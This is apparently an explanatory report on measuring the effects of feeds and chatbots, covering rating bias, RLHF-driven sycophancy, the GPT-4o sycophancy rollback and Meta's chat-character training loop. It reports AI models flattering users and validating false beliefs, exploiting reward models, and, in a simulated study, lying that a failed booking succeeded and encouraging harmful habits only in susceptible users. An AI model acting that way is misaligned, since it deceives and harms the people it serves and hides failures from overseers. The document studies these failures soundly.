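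The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The feed changed little. Games, which had one of the largest increases, went from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommended videos. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to a better choice of videos within each category, but they can't rule out a general increase in people's attachment to the platform. The mix of videos might also have changed because people were watching more at night, when they may prefer games to news. A more direct test would leave the campaign's data out of the recommender's training for half of the treated users and check whether the effect still lasted.

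The control group's recommendations came from a system that also learned from treated users, so the experiment probably understates the campaign's effect. Luo and colleagues expect this error to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day. A campaign aimed at everyone would influence the parts of the recommender that all users share more strongly.

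### Randomizing clusters, regions and periods

The main remedy is to treat people together with those who influence them. Researchers can randomize clusters of connected users, as Kuaishou did, or whole schools, cities or countries. If nothing spills over between clusters, everyone in a treated cluster experiences b + c and everyone in a control cluster experiences neither.

Researchers can also vary the share of people treated. Suppose a platform gives a new feed to 80% of users in some towns and to nobody in others. Outcomes for users with the old feed would then differ by 0.8c between the two kinds of town, so comparing these users estimates the spillover directly.

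These designs sacrifice precision. People in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less new information. If each cluster has m people, and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between clusters, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With clusters of 5,000 and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 51. An experiment with a million people per group would then be as precise as one that individually randomized about 19,600 people per group. Its minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.004 SD to 0.028 SD.

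With few clusters, surveying more people eventually stops helping. If an experiment has 20 regions in each group and ρ is again 0.01, its minimum detectable effect cannot fall below

2.8 × √(2 × 0.01 / 20) ≈ 0.09 SD,

however many people answer the survey. This is more than three times the fall in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The experiment could still detect the 0.12 SD effect in the first row of the table above, so regional randomization is most useful when spillovers are large.

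Data from before the experiment can recover some of the lost precision. In Kuaishou's cluster test, a simple comparison after 28 days put the effect on user retention between −0.32% and 0.66%. Adjusting for earlier behavior narrowed the interval to a quarter of that width, between 0.001% and 0.244%.

Effects can also spread between clusters. More than half of Kuaishou's shares crossed cluster boundaries, and people in different countries watch some of the same videos. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that researchers need detailed data on who is connected to whom to draw good boundaries. Platforms have this data, but outsiders usually don't. Even people in well-separated schools or towns read the same national news, so comparing those places would miss any change in what national outlets publish.

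To prevent symbiosis bias, a company can train each algorithm only on data from its own users. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, this usually reduced the bias more than clustering did. But each algorithm then has less data to learn from than it would after a full launch, which introduces another error. Separating the data would also not capture effects that spread through conversations, creators or norms.

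Alternatively, a platform can run a switchback experiment, giving everyone the new version in some periods and the old version in others. All users have the same version at any moment, so users of one version can't influence users of the other. But effects from one period may carry over into the next, and events such as elections or holidays may fall during one version's periods. Switchbacks work best for effects that appear and disappear quickly. They would work poorly for political attitudes if, as the experiment on X suggests, people keep following accounts they found through an earlier algorithm.

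### Reasons to expect small spillovers

A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that c is large for political attitudes. The strongest evidence of spillovers is about sharing, which always involves at least two people. Changing someone's own feed for weeks usually moves their feelings about the parties by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation (SD). Changing a friend's feed presumably matters less, because it reaches them only through the friend's posts and conversation. Other people's feeds would need five times the influence of one's own for the true effect to be 0.12 SD when b is 0.02 SD.

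That is possible, because c is the sum of the influence of everyone a person encounters. A hundred contacts who each contribute 0.001 SD would be enough. But c could also be close to zero if most contacts have no influence, or if some provoke a reaction in the opposite direction.

Institutions can reduce harm as well as spread it. Felton notes that widespread social media use may push companies to remove harmful content and create demand for tools that limit screen time. An experiment on scattered users would also miss these responses, and so would overstate the harm.

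National trends offer a rough check on the largest claims. Allcott and colleagues cite a growth rate of 0.021 SD a year for affective polarization in the United States, so an effect of 0.12 SD would equal almost six years of growth. Polarization began rising decades before social media, so ranking algorithms cannot explain all of the increase. But the trend doesn't set a firm upper limit on their effect, because other changes in society may have offset part of it.

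Felton argues that trials of individual users are weak evidence against the view that social media has harmed teenagers, but he does not conclude that the view is right. The same caution applies to feeds and polarization. Anyone who treats a null result as proof that an algorithm is harmless is assuming that c is close to zero, while anyone who dismisses the result because the harm must be hidden is assuming that c is large. None of the feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X or Reddit described above estimated c for political attitudes.

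## What a thumbs-up on a chatbot answer measures

Pressing thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is more deliberate than pausing on a video, which is one of the signals used to train feeds. But few people press the button, and those who do can judge the answer only by what they know at that moment.

### Who rates, and when

Most answers never get a rating. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot on which 31% of users rated something, but only 2.6% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down. Users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

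A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer and also chose to rate it, and a model trained to predict ratings learns to predict both. An unrated answer may still be good. When crowdworkers checked a sample of the public chatbot's unrated messages, they judged 82.5% of them good.

*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), a study of customer-service chats, suggests that customers who leave ratings can differ widely from those who don't. About 84% of customers left no rating. Of those who did, 79.7% were positive or neutral, compared with an estimated 45.5% of those who did not. If both figures are right, about 51% of all customers were positive or neutral, and the ratings overstated this share by almost 29 percentage points. However, the 45.5% was inferred from the chats of customers who left no rating, and the gap for today's chatbots could be smaller or reversed.

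Timing matters too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's chat characters, reports that thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, much as hearts did.

### What the rater can know

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes it. The chatbot replies that she is right to stand up for herself, says the law is on her side, and drafts a firm letter. She likes the letter and gives the answer a thumbs-up. But her city requires tenants to give formal notice before withholding rent, and six weeks later the landlord starts eviction proceedings.

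| Quality | Question it answers | The tenant's answer | When she can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are its claims true? | No, it gets the law wrong | Only after checking the law |
| Usefulness | Does it do what she asked? | Yes, the letter is ready to send | At once |
| Pleasantness | Is it agreeable to read? | Yes, it takes her side | At once |
| Later benefit | Is she better off for having it? | No, she may lose her home | After several weeks |

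Her rating is sincere, but it reflects only the two qualities she could judge right away. An answer that explained the notice rule and advised her to keep paying would have served her better, though she might have found it disappointing.

A thumbs-up is better evidence of correctness when the user can check the answer. A programmer who runs a piece of code before rating it, for example, knows whether it works. Ratings are least informative when users can't check an answer and its consequences arrive late, as with much legal, medical and personal advice.

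Ratings predict some later behavior. Han and colleagues found that when the thumbs-up rate on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using Meta's assistant in the second week were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and returning shows engagement rather than benefit, since a tenant who was harmed by the assistant's advice may well come back for help with the eviction notice.

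### How training enlarges a small bias

When developers train a model to earn a reward, they usually penalize it for moving far from its starting behavior. The ideal solution to that problem gives each possible answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z.

Here p₀(y) is the answer's starting probability, r(y) is its reward, and λ is the strength of the training. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ rises slightly, each answer gains or loses probability according to how its reward compares with the model's current average reward:

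rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × [r(y) − average r].

Now let g(y) be the amount of some trait in the answer, such as agreement with the user. Multiplying both sides by g(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which the average amount of the trait changes:

rate of change of average g = average of (g × r) − (average g) × (average r) = Cov(g, r).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. As long as it stays positive, stronger training produces more of the trait, even if the developer does not want the trait and raters do not value it for its own sake.

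Suppose that before training, the model is equally likely to give the tenant the agreeable answer or the cautious one. Among people in her position, 80% would approve of the agreeable answer and 70% of the cautious one. If the reward is the approval rate, the odds of the agreeable answer after training are exp(λ × 0.10) to 1.

| Training strength (λ) | Share of agreeable answers | Average approval |
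|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 62% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 73% | 77.3% |
| 20 | 88% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 99% | 79.9% |

At λ = 10, the model gives the agreeable answer about 73% of the time, up 23 percentage points, while approval has risen by only 2.3 points. A company that tracked only approval would see a slight improvement and could miss a large change in what its model tells people.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the agreeable answer 1% of the time, this kind of reweighting would raise the share to 2.7% at λ = 10 and 60% at λ = 50. If the model never gave that answer, reweighting could not produce it.

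Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to models trained on human preferences. Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. They prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when, among the starting model's answers, agreement with a user's false belief covaries positively with the exponential weight, exp(λ × r). When training is weak, this condition is met if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers receive a lower reward on average.

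To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they had a model write several answers to these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made the selected answers more truthful. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and its overall effect depends on the mix of questions and the size of the score gaps between agreeing and correcting responses.

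Evidence from human raters suggests that their average bias toward validating answers is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The preferred answer was more validating than its rival more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These results weaken the claim that people simply reward flattery. They are less reassuring about training, because the two-answer example shows that strong optimization can amplify a modest bias.

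These datasets contain comparisons between answers, not thumbs ratings, and who does the rating may matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data are partly consistent with this conjecture. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own prompts, favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset whose crowdworkers played the role of the user, they favored it by 3.4 points. The two groups also had different questions and instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

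Developers can counter the bias by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the tenant's case, a penalty of 0.10 would cancel the advantage exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. But developers need a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

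### Anthropic's ratings

The most direct evidence on thumbs ratings comes from the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. They looked for three risks: reality distortion (false beliefs), value judgment distortion (moral judgments that are not the user's own) and action distortion (actions against the user's values). A single transcript rarely shows whether any of these happened, so the researchers mainly measured "potential", meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to them.

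Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. For reality distortion, validating a questionable belief counted as moderate and confirming a delusion as severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale this short. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the main sample, from one week in December 2025, showed severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000.

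The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for all three kinds of distortion.

Thumbs-up rates were well below the baseline in conversations with signs that value judgment or action distortion had actually occurred. They stayed above the baseline in conversations with signs of actual reality distortion, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false.

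The low ratings show that users can penalize harm they have noticed, but not how often they notice it. The researchers identified these two kinds of harm partly by looking for regret, and someone who has just told Claude that its advice backfired is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

Self-selection complicates the high ratings too. The published rate is the share of ratings that are positive, not the share of users who are satisfied. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and risky conversations, and that 1% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. If 2% of satisfied users rate ordinary conversations, the thumbs-up rate is

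(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.01) = 75%.

If risky conversations are more emotional and 4% of satisfied users rate them, 86% of their ratings will be thumbs-up, even though users are no more satisfied than in other conversations. Raters seem to differ from other users. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, compared with 0.048% of ordinary conversations in December 2025. Some of that difference may reflect the different months.

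The comparison also pools more than a year of data. The thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while conversations with potential for distortion became more common. These conversations were therefore concentrated in months when ratings were higher overall, which could account for up to about four percentage points of their advantage. The paper reports a consistent pattern across topics but no comparison within months.

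Some of these objections matter less for training. A company that trains on thumbs ratings uses the same self-selected sample, so a model can learn from the association whatever its cause. But the data can't show how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer to the same question, and that comparison determines the covariance.

Sharma and colleagues tested something closer to this with a preference model, a reward model Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of distorting answers much. So the preference model did not show the apparent bias of the thumbs ratings, but using it to select answers did not correct Claude's existing behavior either.

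### Simulated users who could be exploited

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a chatbot on user feedback can teach it to deceive users. They trained small open models over several rounds on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users could not see the tool's output, and they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

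In another scenario, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement. The researchers made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement and gave these users traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the habit in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The formula for p(y) explains why the other 98% offered no protection. Each prompt has its own set of probabilities, and a prompt can reveal who is asking. Suppose most users approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of sensible advice 80% of the time, while the susceptible few do the reverse. The model will learn to give sensible advice if prompts don't reveal which group a user belongs to. If they do, the chance of encouraging a susceptible user rises from 1% to 80% at λ = 10.

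The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior. Screening out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to target certain users, but it doesn't show that this has happened in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward harm and made those users easy to recognize. Real people may be harder to tell apart, and companies combine user ratings with other rewards. The researchers did not run a trial with real users, partly for ethical reasons.

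Later evidence supports parts of this account. Meta's experiment with hearts and the GPT-4o update both changed how a model treated real users, but neither showed a model singling out susceptible people. Personal information can make a model more agreeable. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The questions were synthetic. The models had also received no special training on thumbs ratings, so the result does not show that user feedback caused the increase.

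### Which lessons from feeds apply to chat

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that chat models could form a tighter feedback loop with users than social media feeds do. A chat model writes its answer for one person, who may explain what they fear or why they disliked the last answer, and some products store these details for later conversations. They present this as a hypothesis about how the technology works, not as evidence that chat is more harmful.

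A feed can show only posts that already exist, but a chat model can write a new answer telling a particular tenant that she is right about her landlord. A measure becomes less reliable when a company optimizes for it, and this applies to chat at least as strongly as to feeds, because the model can produce answers unlike any that people had rated.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test many possible rewards for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In one set of tests, a language model wrote several replies and the system selected the one with the highest predicted reward. A reward based only on whether the user would agree with the chatbot produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from a balanced mix of 26 signals. But rewards of this kind drew shorter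 messages from users. Signs of distress also fell, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

The balanced mix avoided these problems when the system used it to select replies. But when the researchers trained a model on the same reward with reinforcement learning, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users became more disengaged, even though the reward penalized disengagement. A gentler method, which trained the model to prefer the better of its own candidate replies, performed well enough that the company tested it on real users, and more of them kept coming back. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward can be safe for selecting replies but unsafe for training. Similarly, a formula that works for reranking posts may not be a good reward for a chat model.

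On a social network, a treated user's posts and shares reach other users directly, as they did in Kuaishou's tests of video sharing. Chatbot users don't normally see one another's conversations, so effects mostly don't spread this way. But users act on the answers, and that affects other people. The tenant's landlord receives her letter, and some partners and relatives of Claude users received messages that Claude had drafted. A comparison of users can still miss these effects. Many of the people affected may not use the chatbot at all, and the company's logs won't show what happened to them.

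Chatbots also have no close equivalent of the political posts by strangers that the feed experiments moved up or down, so the estimates from those experiments are a poor guide to how large an effect a flattering chatbot might have. The finding that some effects outlast a test may apply better to chatbots. On X, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. A chatbot's stored memories could play a similar role, because a flattering version might save a one-sided account of a user's marriage that later versions would rely on.

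Finally, a feed depends on many creators, who may take weeks or months to adapt to a new ranking and have little reason to adapt if only a few users are in the test. A chat model's answers change as soon as the company installs a new version, so even a small test can measure the immediate effect on users. The model adapts more slowly, when the company trains the next one on users' ratings of the new version. If the company pools ratings of both versions, the next model will learn from both, much as two feed algorithms can learn from each other's users during a test.

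When many people create content, one person's bias may offset another's. A bias in a single widely used model reaches all of its users at once, so they may err in the same direction. But that bias is easier to remove, because a company can replace one model faster than it can persuade millions of people to post differently.

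## What company launch tests detected: GPT-4o and Meta's chat characters

Companies use launch tests to measure how good a new model is. Outsiders can judge those tests by comparing the results with later events, and two companies have published enough detail to do this. OpenAI explained why a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days had passed its tests, and Meta reported test results for eight successive models behind its chat characters, including one that did badly.

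### How the GPT-4o update passed

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. It ran fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as math, coding and chat. It ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch and focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff did a "vibe check", talking to the model and judging how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage.

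*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The company A/B tested several candidates for that month's GPT-4o update. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

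OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written rules for model behavior discouraged it. Managers weighed favorable numbers against the impressions of a few experts and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise. In one that Fortune describes, the chatbot warmly encouraged a person who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

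The A/B test may have been right about what it measured. The loudest critics were a minority of users, and someone who sees one flattering answer may not realize that the model flatters everyone. An average can also rise when an update severely harms a few people. If 20% of users return on a given day, and an update raises this to 21% for 999 of every 1,000 users but permanently drives away the other one, the average still rises to 20.98%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so such an update would drive away 500,000 of them.

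If the update made those people dependent, so that they returned every day, the average would rise to 21.08%, and the test would count this harm as part of the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back daily for many hours during the spring and summer of 2025. They found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. These case reports show that very heavy use can accompany serious harm, but they can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, and HH was live for only a few days of that period.

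### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI was more certain about its launch process than about why the model behaved as it did. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, fresher training data, and other changes. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

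A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges users had liked.

Simple arithmetic shows how two changes could each pass a test and still fail together. With invented numbers, suppose that the main reward scores a candid answer 0.06 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.10 higher. If one change gives the thumbs reward 20% of the total weight, the candid answer keeps its lead:

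0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.028

If a second change moves another 20% of the weight from the main reward to the thumbs reward, the flattering answer moves ahead:

0.6 × 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.004

OpenAI could test whether something like this happened by training a version with every combination of the changes, which would be eight versions for three changes, and measuring sycophancy in each. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its accounts, so the thumbs reward is a plausible but unproven cause.

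OpenAI went back to a version known as GG, which was released in March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain GG's behavior.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on another approval signal, users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT collected these choices millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on them improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe.

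The control group in the A/B test presumably used GG, which was the current version at the time and was also sycophantic. If so, the test compared a flattering model with a more flattering one, and it could not have shown how either compared with a model that didn't flatter.

### Changes to OpenAI's tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good, and to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On fixed prompts, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

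HH had shown the need to measure flattery itself, and the second result does this in real conversations instead of measuring users' reactions to it. However, if the same kind of grader scored both the training and the test, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well with that grader. Independent human ratings of a sample of answers would help check this.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that emotional dependency remained hard to measure. In October 2025, it added evaluation sets for sensitive conversations. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior.

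*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary pre-launch evaluations give little idea of how often a failure will occur in use, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and often look like tests to the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader method. Researchers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. They then grade the replacements and estimate how often each kind of bad behavior will occur after launch.

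The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behavior. Its typical error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, it might predict 15 or about 7. It can't measure behavior rarer than one message in 200,000. A replay like this could have revealed HH's flattery before launch if someone had graded the answers for it. But it simulates only a single answer in a past conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have believed the flattery, acted on it or come back more often.

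### Continued pressure to use feedback

OpenAI kept using approval signals after the rollback. It said it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change would measure approval over a longer period, but it would still not measure outcomes such as well-being.

Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and shared goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that engagement measures were taking precedence in the later stages of training.

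*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now enjoy the benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled its effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump", not just a statistically significant one. That suggests the usage tests had more than enough statistical power to detect the changes they were designed to measure.

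OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom protested that newer models did not understand them the same way. Their loyalty is a strong approval signal, but we can't infer from it whether GPT-4o was good for them.

### Meta's training loop

On Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, people can create AI characters and chat with them. Meta built 15 successive models for these characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the process, which starts again after each release:

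1. Meta takes a filtered sample of recent conversations and limits how many can come from any one character.
2. Trained annotators compare possible replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. A reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
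4. Existing models write several replies to each prompt from users. Meta keeps the highest-scoring reply if it passes a threshold, and fine-tunes the new model on these replies.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the new model's scores higher still.
6. Meta tests the model offline, then compares it with the current one in an A/B test.

The goal is engagement, but this process uses it directly only in the last step. Engineers have no formula for how a small change to a model's internal settings will affect the time people spend chatting, so they train against the reward model as a substitute.

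Before each A/B test, Meta also calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new model's reply higher than the old one's. A win rate of 50% means no predicted improvement. Meta calculates it separately for prompts from ordinary users and from internal testers.

### Seven days of engagement

Each A/B test lasted a week and typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one. Meta reports two main measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. The table shows the results for the eight models released after the launch, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

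| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
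| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

By Meta's own figures, six of the eight models raised both breadth and depth, and four of them had significant gains on both. Meta reported in its summary that seven models raised both, but seven is the count for each measure taken separately. Version 8 had a lower estimate for breadth, and version 12 had a lower estimate for depth.

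Depth can mislead because it leaves out anyone who didn't engage. Suppose that 60 light users send 5 messages each and 40 heavy users send 30 each, for an average of 15. If a new model causes 20 of the light users to stop chatting, the average among the remaining users rises to 17.5, even though nobody has sent more messages. But breadth would fall, so the versions that gained on both measures probably did get people to chat more.

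Meta's tests, like OpenAI's, bundled several changes together. Version 9 was the first to let users ask a character for pictures, and Meta links that version's 1.7% gain in breadth to the feature. Version 10 added pictures that characters send unprompted, alongside other improvements. The gains therefore don't measure the effect of the reward model alone.

If every change in depth had lasted and compounded, version 15 would have had about 74% more depth than version 7. The true figure could be quite different, because part of a one-week gain may have come from novelty. A year-long comparison with a group kept on version 7 would have measured the actual difference.

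### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of the eight models on user prompts, but people chatted with it less. Meta concludes that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher.

The drop in depth was only just significant. If none of the eight models had any real effect on depth, at least one would still show a significant drop about 18% of the time. The stronger evidence of failure is that the predicted improvement was the largest of the series, yet the test found no gain on either measure.

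Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Its own results give this rule little support, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user prompts and produced large gains. Version 14 came out after Meta adopted the rule. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But version 12 was the only failure among eight models, so many rules would fit the data.

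### What Meta did with thumbs-ups

Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would continue the chat within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices. But Meta judged such predictions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because the model could easily raise its score on each one without improving its replies.

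One problem was delayed feedback. Users often gave no rating when a character asked a clarifying question and then rated the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over useful questions. Another problem was that thumbs-ups clustered at the end of chats, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. Meta compares the resulting bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy, though a polite farewell is far less worrying than agreement with a false belief.

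The predictors also relied too much on context. If a user was already happy, the next reply got a high score whatever its quality. The proportion of positive reactions differed between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor could predict reactions well just by recognizing the kind of chat. A bonus that depends only on the earlier conversation cancels out when the system compares several replies to the same prompt. But the reliance on context would still matter if a reply could earn a higher score by steering the chat toward romance, for example.

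Meta nevertheless used the predictions for continued chats and thumbs-ups as additional scores when it selected replies for fine-tuning. This limits how far the model can move in one round. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are flattering and the scoring always ranks flattery first. If the model writes eight replies to each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one flattering reply is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%,

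so flattery can make up no more than 7.7% of the selected replies. But if the next model copies that share and goes through the same selection, the share rises to 47%. Meta mixes in other training data and relies mainly on annotators' preferences, so any real drift should be much slower. The example shows why a safeguard that works within one round may not hold over 15.

### Failing the metric and the metric failing

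Meta used a reward-model score as a proxy for engagement. Version 12 of its chat-character model scored higher, but Meta's test, a week of real use, showed no gain in engagement.

With HH, the metric failed. Users approved of the model and came back more often, which OpenAI counted as success in its test, but within days the company decided that the launch had been a mistake. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same favorable result with more confidence. A longer one might have found that people tired of the flattery, as they tired of low-quality videos on YouTube, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to know.

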